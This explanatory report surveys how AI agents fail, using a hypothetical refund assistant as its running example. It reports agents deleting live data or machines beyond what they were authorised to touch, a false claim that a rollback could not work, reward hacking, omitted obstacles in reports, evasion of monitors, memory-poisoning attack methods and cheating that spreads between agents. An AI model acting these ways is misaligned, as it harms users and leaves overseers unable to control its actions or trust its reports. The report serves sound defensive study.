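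authority = A(shop) ∩ A(assistant) ∩ A(customer)

Here A is a set of permitted actions, and ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in all the sets. The rule blocks the refund for the sister's order because the customer has no rights over that order. If the shop applied it strictly, the rule would also block legitimate refunds, as would the similar rule that David C passed on. To allow these, the shop would have to give customers a narrow right to claim refunds on their own orders under its conditions, and have the payment tool enforce those conditions.

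Checking such rules need not slow an agent noticeably. Tallam's test implementation decided each case in a few millionths of a second, although Tallam has not yet tested the full design with a live agent. Like CaMeL, the design does not protect against a customer who lies.

### Agents that delete the wrong thing

An agent that issues a wrong refund loses a known amount of money, but one that deletes data can do far more damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and recovered the records. Replit's chief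 executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

The instruction to change nothing was only text in the agent's context. The agent still had permission to delete live data, although it did not need that permission to write code. Its false statement about the rollback was nearly as dangerous as the deletion, because a user who believed it might not have tried to recover the data.

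OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, describes a case from a simulated deployment based on OpenAI's internal traffic. The user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, numbered 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol did not find those names where it looked. It picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without the user's confirmation, stopped programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later reported that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. If its permissions had covered only the three named machines, its attempt to act on the others would have failed with an error message.

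Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model sorted the reports into categories and classified 622 (17.2%) as involving destructive actions. Of all the reports, it rated 121 (3.4%) as severe and 1,468 (40.7%) as causing no real damage. The collection can't show how often agents fail, because nobody verified the reports, people probably post more about disasters than about near misses, and the number of uneventful runs is unknown.

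Newer models seem to misbehave less often. One OpenAI test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation probably reflects daily use better than the test does, and it showed a real but far from complete improvement.

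### Passing the check without doing the task

Developers often use a check to decide when an agent has finished. Suppose the shop's harness treats a claim as settled when the order's status reads "refunded". If the payment tool keeps failing, an agent that can edit orders can change the status itself. The shop's statistics then count the claim as settled, although the customer hasn't received the refund. This is reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the measure of success but not its purpose.

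The security company Gray Swan measures such cheating on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

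One of Gray Swan's examples also shows how similar cheating can be to simply destroying data. An agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have rated the agent's work as good.

The choice of model matters, but a shop can't multiply 0.8% by its daily refunds to predict how many will go wrong, because the rates in this and other tests depend on the scenarios. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for banned shortcuts in security exercises where an agent hunts for a hidden piece of text within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra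 and were tested on harder tasks, so progress explains only part of the gap between their rates and GPT-6.2 Astra's.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure lowered the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a prompt against it. The method of cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test.

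That shift suggests that a better defence is for the shop to settle claims using the payment company's record, which the agent can't edit, and to remove the agent's permission to change an order's status. The agent could still pay the wrong person, but it could no longer be credited with a payment it hadn't made.

### False reports of finished work

An agent can also act correctly and then misreport the result. Suppose the payment tool times out during a refund, and the model, trained on many conversations in which refund requests succeed, writes that the money is on its way. The customer waits a week before complaining. The harm is greater in a longer workflow, because the next step may rely on the false report.

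OpenAI's results from November 2026 show that models can become more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work even as other problems diminish. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that restates the company's findings, reports that both models were more likely to do this than GPT-6 Astra, though they performed about as well on most alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they increased in two tests, where the obstacle might be a missing file, and extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, reduce them substantially.

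The model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test also reports obstacles less reliably than its predecessor. These results are compatible because an agent can work around a missing file in a permitted way and not mention it. The agent has broken no rule, but its user will trust the result too much. Companies sometimes treat deception as a reason to hold a model back. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Astra, the model between these two, did not meet OpenAI's safety standards.

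Asking the agent afterwards what it did is a weak test. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit them and described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI considers it possible that some misunderstood the rules. Whether a false report is a lie or a misunderstanding makes little difference to the shop. The harness can withhold the message "your money is on its way" until the payment company confirms the transaction, and automatically attach any tool errors to the agent's report.

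### What the safeguards cost

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. It adds little overhead while the agent runs, but someone has to work out what each task requires and update the permissions when the task changes. If the shop starts offering exchanges, version C will fail on its first exchange until an employee grants it access to the stock system. Under deadline pressure, it is tempting to grant access to everything instead.

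Spending limits are easier to set. With a limit of $100 per refund and $2,000 per day, the coffee machine refund goes to an employee, and a fault that repeats all night can cost at most $2,000. But the daily limit also blocks legitimate refunds on busy days. After a product recall, for example, the assistant would stop once it had issued twenty $100 refunds, when customers most need quick answers.

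Some actions can be made reversible. The shop can mark an order as deleted and erase it a month later, or hold each refund for an hour before sending it. Deleted data then takes up storage for longer, customers wait an extra hour for refunds, and the delay helps only if a person or program checks for errors in that time. If the payment tool times out after paying, a retry may also pay the refund again, so the harness should give each refund a unique number that the payment company will accept only once.

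A checkpoint is a point where the harness checks the work so far before the agent continues. In the earlier 50-step task with 99% accuracy per step, suppose a check after every ten steps finds any error, and the agent repeats those ten steps if there was one. Each block then takes 10/0.99¹⁰, or about 11 steps on average, and the task takes about 55. With a single check at the end, the agent would have to repeat the whole task after any error, and would take about 83 steps on average. Frequent checks can save time if they are quick and the agent can safely repeat the steps. It can't safely repeat a payment, so version C needs its most careful check immediately before one.

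Tallam lists six things a harness could do at such a point besides allowing or refusing an action: pause, pass the case to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the details of the action, postpone it or undo an earlier one. For the coffee machine, the most useful response would be to pause and ask the customer which order arrived damaged, without taking up any employee's time.

Some companies use a second system to monitor the agent. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in its public products, which The Next Web (2026) reports requires 20% more computing. Monitors can miss things, however. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors in some tests.

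Human approval is the most flexible safeguard, but it takes the most attention. If the shop handles 400 refunds a day and an employee needs two minutes for each, approving all of them takes more than 13 hours, which is most of the time the assistant was supposed to save. If only refunds over $100 need approval, and one in ten is that large, the work falls to 80 minutes. The other 360 go out unchecked, and the shop could lose at most $100 on each. Under either policy, claims that need approval and arrive at night wait until morning.

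Approval also becomes a weaker check as the agent improves. If one refund in 100 is wrong, an employee who approves everything without reading will be right 99% of the time and will have little reason to notice the habit. The shop could test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many the employee stops.

The content of the approval screen matters as much as the time an employee spends reviewing it. The model's summary of the coffee machine case might read "damaged item, delivered 12 days ago, refund $240, within policy", and a careful employee would approve it. If the screen instead shows the customer's message beside the order record, the employee has a good chance of noticing that one mentions a kettle and the other a coffee machine.

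## Failures that persist in memory and spread between agents

The coffee machine refund costs the shop money once. If version C saves a note about the refund, it can repeat the mistake in next week's refunds. If the shop divides the work among several agents, the mistake can also spread to agents that never received the customer's message.

### How an agent writes and rereads its memory

A model keeps nothing between sessions, so the harness has to store whatever the agent will need later. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which keeps track of the current task, from long-term memory, which is often a database searched by similarity. Version C's notes are long-term memory.

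Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two operations:

c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t))

M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

Before session t, a search ρ selects the entries c in memory M that fit the new request x, and the harness adds them to the context. After the session, a writing step U turns the session record τ into new or changed entries. In many systems, a model does the writing. It may summarize, extract facts or merge the new entry with old ones, and a summary can easily omit who made a statement.

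Suppose the shop requires a photo with every damage claim.

1. A customer reports a cracked $40 teapot and adds that one of the shop's employees said photos were no longer necessary for china.
2. The assistant asks for a photo anyway, receives one and pays correctly.
3. When the session ends, the model writes the note "Photos no longer necessary for china."
4. A week later, another customer reports a broken $35 vase without a photo. The search returns the note, and the assistant pays.
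5. The model writes a second note: "Refunded a vase without a photo, in line with current practice."

The only failure in the first customer's session was the note. If an employee later finds and deletes it, the second note will remain, and it reads like a precedent. The customer in step 1 may have been lying, but an honest exception can have the same effect. If an employee once approves a refund after 45 days for a loyal customer, the note may say that the shop accepts returns for 45 days.

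A bad entry has to pass three stages, which *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) calls writing, retrieval and utilization. If w is the chance that the agent stores the entry, r the chance that a later search returns it and u the chance that the agent then acts on it, the expected number of affected sessions among n later ones is

n · w · r · u

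With w = 1, r = 0.6 and u = 0.25, the teapot note would affect 30 of the next 200 china claims. Without memory, the customer's false statement could have misled the assistant in one session at most.

### Memory-poisoning experiments

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed an attacker with a lot of access, who could add records to the agent's memory and knew which embedding model its search used. A program searched for a short trigger phrase that moved any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, next to the planted records. Requests with the trigger retrieved those records, while other requests rarely did, so the agent seemed normal in ordinary use.

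The researchers attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. Planted records made up less than 0.1% of the memory. The search returned them 82% of the time, and the complete attack succeeded 63% of the time. The abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which fits the retrieval figure better than the figure for the complete attack. To attack the shop this way, an attacker would first have to break into the system that stores the notes. Getting the trigger into a request would be easy, since anyone can pose as a customer.

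A later attack, MINJA, needs no write access. The attacker sends requests like any other user, worded so that the agent writes the harmful records itself. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites MINJA's reported success rates of over 95% for planting the records and over 70% for the attack on most datasets, but argues that the tests largely used idealized settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) similarly criticizes an attack through web pages, which worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would stop it.

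The attacker in *MemoryDojo* can do much less. They can only add text to one tool result in one session, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. They can't edit the memory, the user's requests or any later tool result. Yang and colleagues tested this attack with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems in 93 runs of 3 to 35 tasks each. They used a plain version of the injected text and a version that another model had refined by rehearsing against each memory system. The table gives the rate for the plain version, then for the refined one.

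| Memory system | Runs in which the agent stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which it did what the attacker wanted | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% / 98% | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% | 46% / 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% / 100% | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% | 25% / 30% |
| Letta | 99% / 96% | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% | 17% / 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% / 77% | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% | 15% / 40% |
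| Memora | 98% / 99% | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% | 39% / 67% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, so most of the differences arose later. Graphiti's search returns short facts about how things are related, and these often omitted the attacker's instruction. Mem0 extracts facts when it writes to memory, which seems to have filtered out some attacks.

The refined text often had no effect at first. With Mem0, the agent obeyed it in 10% of runs during the session when it read the text, but in 40% of runs it obeyed at least once afterwards. A security test that ends with the first session would miss many of these attacks. The text also spread to new memory entries, because an agent that followed it recorded having done so. With A-MEM, when a search returned the refined text, 63% of the time the results included at least one entry that had picked up the attack in a later session.

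A fuller memory weakened the attack. After about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 0–5% of later tasks, although with Memora this happened at least once in 45% of runs. The shop's memory would soon hold far more than 50 sessions, but nearly all of its notes and requests concern refunds, while the test conversations covered many subjects. A hostile note about refunds might therefore be retrieved more often than in this test.

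Yang and colleagues did not test defences. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that moderation filters and memory cleaning have failed against MINJA because its records look like plausible work instructions. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack in which every stored experience is harmless by itself but harmful in combination, so reviewing entries one at a time would not reveal the attack.

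The shop's problem is easier than a general assistant's because the shop knows what its notes are for. The harness can store fixed fields, such as the order number, item and outcome, and take rules only from the policy pages. It can also limit each note to sessions with the same customer, which would have kept the teapot note from reaching the buyer of the vase. The assistant would then be unable to notice that many customers are reporting cracks in the same kettle model, so an employee would have to look for such patterns.

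### Contamination within one session

The context of a long session can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose a kettle was delivered 38 days ago. The customer mentions that they were abroad and picked up the parcel from a neighbour ten days after delivery. The assistant replies that the customer has therefore had the kettle for 28 days. Several messages later, the customer asks whether 28 days is within the return period, and the assistant says yes. The customer then asks for a refund, and the assistant issues it.

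In the coffee machine case, a reviewer could point to the step where the model chose the wrong order. Here each reply follows reasonably from the one before, but the payment breaks the shop's rule, which counts from the delivery date. A reviewer would catch this by comparing the payment with the delivery date in the database, but not by comparing each step with the previous one.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how strongly one part of a session affects the next. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that every correct program fails. Their instructions were to report any problem they could not solve as specified and not to write code just to satisfy the tests, so an agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated. Some agents saw a teammate's successful cheat while working on one problem, then received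 another problem with no teammates' work in view. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70% of these agents cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat.

When a fresh agent took over the new problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session removed most of the effect, just as removing earlier turns helped in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. In the poisoning results, however, notes carried the attack forward. The likely reason for the difference is that an attacker words a text to survive summarizing, whereas an agent's notes on a programming problem may leave out how it passed a test.

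### What gets lost or trusted between agents

Suppose the shop splits version C into three agents. An intake agent reads the customer's message, an order agent finds the purchase and a payment agent issues the refund. The agent that reads strangers' text can't make payments, as with CaMeL's quarantined model. But each agent has its own context and receives only what the others pass on. The intake agent may shorten "my kettle arrived cracked" to "damaged item, latest order". If the latest order is a coffee machine, the payment agent can't detect the mistake because it never received the word "kettle".

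The payment agent may also trust the request because it comes from the shop's own order agent, even though that agent is only repeating a customer's claim. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the attacks that got past CaMeL exploited this kind of trust. Agents may also duplicate work, for example when a customer complains by email and by chat and two intake agents each start a refund. The unique number that protects against repeated payments helps here only if the harness derives it from the order, because otherwise each request would get its own number.

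Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied traces of such teams and created the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which groups 14 failure modes into three categories. In the shop, letting two agents start the same refund would be a system design issue. Losing the word "kettle" would be inter-agent misalignment, and paying the refund without checking the item against the complaint would be a task verification failure.

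To test whether people would apply the labels in the same way, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators would have agreed half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. That is high, but 15 traces is a small sample, and annotators can agree on a label without knowing whether that fault caused the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy, allows several labels per run because causes often interact. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often successful teams miscommunicate in the same ways.

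*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples that fit MAST. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. In the other, agents criticized one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared, and more discussion made the team perform worse.

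### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders that all used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

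27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500

or $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up one goal or compromise on both.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently when the task was to build a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

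Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. They used a model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less often than single agents. Coders tended to finish their own modules and to ignore, excuse or pass on problems elsewhere. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4.

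The adjustment can't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because runs where an agent tests and fixes the program may also differ in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Most of the obvious remedies failed on the sepsis task. Review by other coders, separate reviewers or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, or to report concerns to the manager, did not work.

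Putting one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, usually helped. The most reliable remedy also had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. This combination brought teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task and closed most of the gap on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap there.

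For the shop, this suggests making one agent responsible for checking the whole refund, from the customer's message to the payment, and letting it stop the payment. That would probably achieve more than asking all three agents to "be careful".

### Cheating that spreads

Agents working in a team can also copy a bad method from each other. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, using the same kind of faulty programming test. In the main team experiment, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' code, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

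Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Recorded cheats seem to give agents both permission to cheat and a working method, and marking a cheat as rejected removes only the permission.

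Warnings from honest agents worked best early. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. In a test of the same warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat had an accepted label, and 20% cheated when it did not. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

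These rates depend on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one company's models are not always safer. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. No honest program could pass the faulty test, but a refund agent normally has an honest way to settle a claim. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

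The shop's agents might share a log of settled claims. If one agent fakes a settlement by editing an order's status, the others may copy the method, so the log should list only refunds that the payment company has confirmed. Keeping rejected attempts out of the log also seems sensible, though Vaid did not test whether removing them stops the spread.

### Agents that serve different people

The teams in these experiments had a common task, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and had to share a limited resource. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows give the share of the best achievable value, and the clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without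 leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per user | Remedy that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to maximize the total value |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% | A known priority order and an early decision to drop the last item (97%) |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter instructions for booking urgent patients (95.3%) |
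| Group order or booking | Honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team | | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

In the computing budget task, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. In the clinic task, agents frequently had all the facts about an urgent patient but still offered a later date or other advice.

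In the group orders, a handover could fail even when an agent sent the message. In 94–99% of cases, the agent that placed the order either already had the user's special request or had been sent it by another agent. But the request was in the ordering agent's context at checkout only 47–67% of the time, because the agent could check out before reading its messages. Agents with the request in context honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for agents without it. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, although Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that these claims caused the failures.

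A remedy that worked in one setting could do little in another. A lead agent greatly improved the use of the computing budget and, with up to eight users, outperformed the coordinator. For group orders, allowing only a lead to check out rescued 47.4% of Opus 5's failed runs, only slightly more than the 45.5% rescued by running them again. Having a lead did not solve the problem of unread messages, and requiring the agent to read its messages before checkout rescued 73.1% of the failed runs.

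### When one agent is enough

Letting agents communicate more can lower their success rate. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could only read shared notes and the calendar succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those that could also message one another. When all the facts about each patient were in one call, GPT-5.6 Terra's team nearly matched its coordinator (89.6% versus 89.9%).

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice between one agent and several. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier work by the same group, which covered 260 configurations and found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps depend on one another. They also cite a finding that one agent often does as well as a team of agents that all use the same model.

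Teams of agents can still be useful when the work divides naturally, and shared memory can spread good ideas as easily as bad ones. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), one of four agents found a quirk in the software that controlled their characters and warned the others 19 minutes into the game. A helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs written by all four.

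Nobody knows how often real groups of agents fail in these ways. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no program could meet at the same time, Vaid chose tests that no honest program could pass, and Paliskara and colleagues made every resource too scarce. Such conflicts make differences easier to measure, but they may be rarer or milder in ordinary work. Real groups may also include agents from several companies, with no common manager to appoint a lead. Anthropic's researchers write in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that they still have "a lot of uncertainty" about how agents will interact at scale.

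A refund takes only a few steps, and each depends on the one before, so a team of agents would do little to improve the shop's speed or accuracy. The best reason to add a second agent is to keep the one that reads customers' messages away from the payment tool. The two can then exchange a short form with the order number, the item and the reported damage. The harness can compare this form with the order record before the shop sends any money.

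## What NIST's Generative AI Profile covers and what it leaves out

If the shop wanted an official list of risks to check version C against, it would probably start with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), also called NIST AI 600-1. The profile covers false and harmful content well and names several attacks on applications, but it contains almost nothing about agents.

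### How the profile works

The profile applies NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, to generative AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for the profile.

The framework divides risk management into four functions. Under these, the profile suggests 212 actions.

| Function | Purpose | Suggested actions | An example for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
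| Govern | Policies and responsibilities | 58 | List every supplier with access to the shop's content |
| Map | The system's purpose, setting and possible effects | 39 | Write down which outside data the assistant relies on |
| Measure | Tests and tracking of risks | 72 | Check the sources and citations in its drafts |
| Manage | Responses to risks and incidents | 43 | Record errors and near misses |

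Each action has a code and tags for the risks it addresses. For example, GV-3.2-005 is the fifth action under a part of the framework called Govern 3.2. Its full text is "Engage in threat modeling to anticipate potential risks from GAI [generative AI] systems". The shop would have to work out for itself how to do this for a refund assistant. NIST adds that not every action applies to every organization, so advice for companies that train models may be irrelevant to a shop that only uses one.

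Six of the profile's twelve risks clearly concern the refund assistant. They are confabulation, data privacy, information integrity, information security, human-AI configuration (which includes trusting a system too much or too little), and value chain and component integration (risks from suppliers' data, models and software). The other six are harmful bias, dangerous or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, intellectual property, environmental impacts, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

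Harmful bias could also matter to the shop. NIST notes that models may work less well in some dialects and in languages other than English. A customer who struggles to describe the cracked kettle in English might therefore not get a refund that a fluent writer would. The shop could easily overlook this, because a wrongly refused refund doesn't show up as a loss in its accounts.

### Limits that NIST states

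The public working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before release, and incident disclosure. Content provenance means recording where a text or image came from and how it has changed, for instance with a watermark. The group's focus strongly shaped the profile, which mentions provenance in 36 of its 212 actions and software agents in one.

It even affects advice that would otherwise suit version C well. One suggested action is to record each case in which a person or another system overrides the AI's decision. The shop could learn a lot from such a record, but the only check suggested is whether the overrides are linked to content provenance. An employee would stop the coffee machine refund because the customer was writing about a kettle, not because of provenance.

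NIST also limited the profile to risks supported by evidence at the time and left out speculative risks of more advanced systems. That was reasonable in July 2024. Researchers had already demonstrated indirect prompt injection, but most of the experiments on long workflows, memory and teams of agents date from 2025 and 2026. NIST promised to add risks and actions in future revisions as evidence emerged.

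The profile supplements NIST's general framework, whose actions still apply to generative AI. A topic missing from the profile may therefore be covered elsewhere in NIST's advice.

### The failures compared with the profile

The table below compares the failure modes explained so far with the profile's text. "Named" means the profile describes the failure itself, and "partly covered" means it describes a similar problem or only one aspect of the failure.

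| Failure mode | Coverage | What the profile contains |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Named | One of the twelve risks |
| Too much trust in the output | Named | Automation bias, under human-AI configuration |
| Invented software packages | Partly covered | Compromised dependencies, but not invented names |
| Output that another program executes | Partly covered | Review of generated code, but not escaping or parameterised queries |
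| Missing, outdated or contradictory passages | Partly covered | A check that retrieved data "is grounded" |
| Wrong answer from the right passage | Named | Confabulation includes output that diverges from the input |
| Citations that do not support the answer | Named | Review of sources and citations before and after release |
| Passages that the user may not see | Partly covered | Leaks of personal data, mainly from training data |
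| Generated text that returns to the store | Partly covered | Model collapse, a similar problem in training data |
| Indirect prompt injection | Named | A definition and two possible effects |
| Knowledge-base poisoning | Partly covered | Data poisoning, defined only for training data |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | Partly covered | Third-party plugins, but not their descriptions |
| Errors that carry through many steps | Absent | |
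| Excessive agency and confused deputies | Absent | |
| Reward hacking | Absent | |
| False reports of finished work | Partly covered | They could count as confabulation |
| False or hostile entries in memory | Absent | |
| Failures between agents | Absent | |

The five failures that the profile leaves out all arise when a model acts, remembers or works with other agents. So the profile becomes much less useful when the shop moves from version B to version C.

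The term "autonomous agents" appears once in NIST's Generative AI Profile, in a list of security threats that also includes reverse engineering and model theft. Everywhere else in the profile, "agents" refers to chemical or biological substances. The profile does not discuss agent memory.

Nine of the profile's suggested actions mention retrieval-augmented generation, mostly as a way to adapt or improve a model. The most useful one is to reassess a model's risks after adding retrieval, which the shop should do when it moves from version A to version B.

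The Profile discusses the tools a model can use mainly as plugins. An appendix warns that the content plugins deliver often has "inconsistent or insufficient access control". The section on weapons also recommends monitoring which tools an AI system can reach. However, none of the Profile's 212 suggested actions is to restrict what a model may do with a tool, such as how much money it may pay out.

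The label "partly covered" can also obscure a gap. For example, when the stranger emails the shop a false address for its refund form, the email contains no instruction and doesn't alter any training data, so it is neither indirect prompt injection nor data poisoning as NIST defines them. A shop that tested for both would still miss this attack.

The profile warns that attackers can use indirect prompt injection to steal data or run malicious code. It treats suppliers' components as a separate risk and recommends assessing vendors, monitoring their systems and planning for their failures. It also recommends monitoring after release and testing in realistic conditions, because laboratory tests can miss problems that appear in use.

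An organization that followed the profile carefully might also discover failures the profile doesn't list, because one action recommends adversarial exercises to find "anomalous or unforeseen failure modes". That is good advice, but the results depend on what the testers think to try. A team that focuses on getting the refund assistant to produce abusive language will probably never test it with a message from a customer who has two recent orders.

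### What NIST has published since

NIST's newer documents call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with the new one. The order applies to federal departments and agencies, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some still write "AI". Only the vocabulary has changed. AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but in NIST's new documents even the shop's refund assistant would be an "SI agent". NIST has left its older publications unchanged, so the 2024 profile still refers to AI.

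The closest thing to a set of concrete controls for agents is COSIS, a NIST project called COSAiS until October. It will produce overlays, which adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to particular kinds of system. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, such as access restrictions and audit records. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents. The page had an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents when NIST last updated it on October 20, 14 months after the original concept paper.

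Even when finished, the overlays may not cover all of version C's failures. They are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. The coffee machine refund doesn't expose confidential information, corrupt a record or interrupt a service, so controls designed for those purposes could easily miss it.

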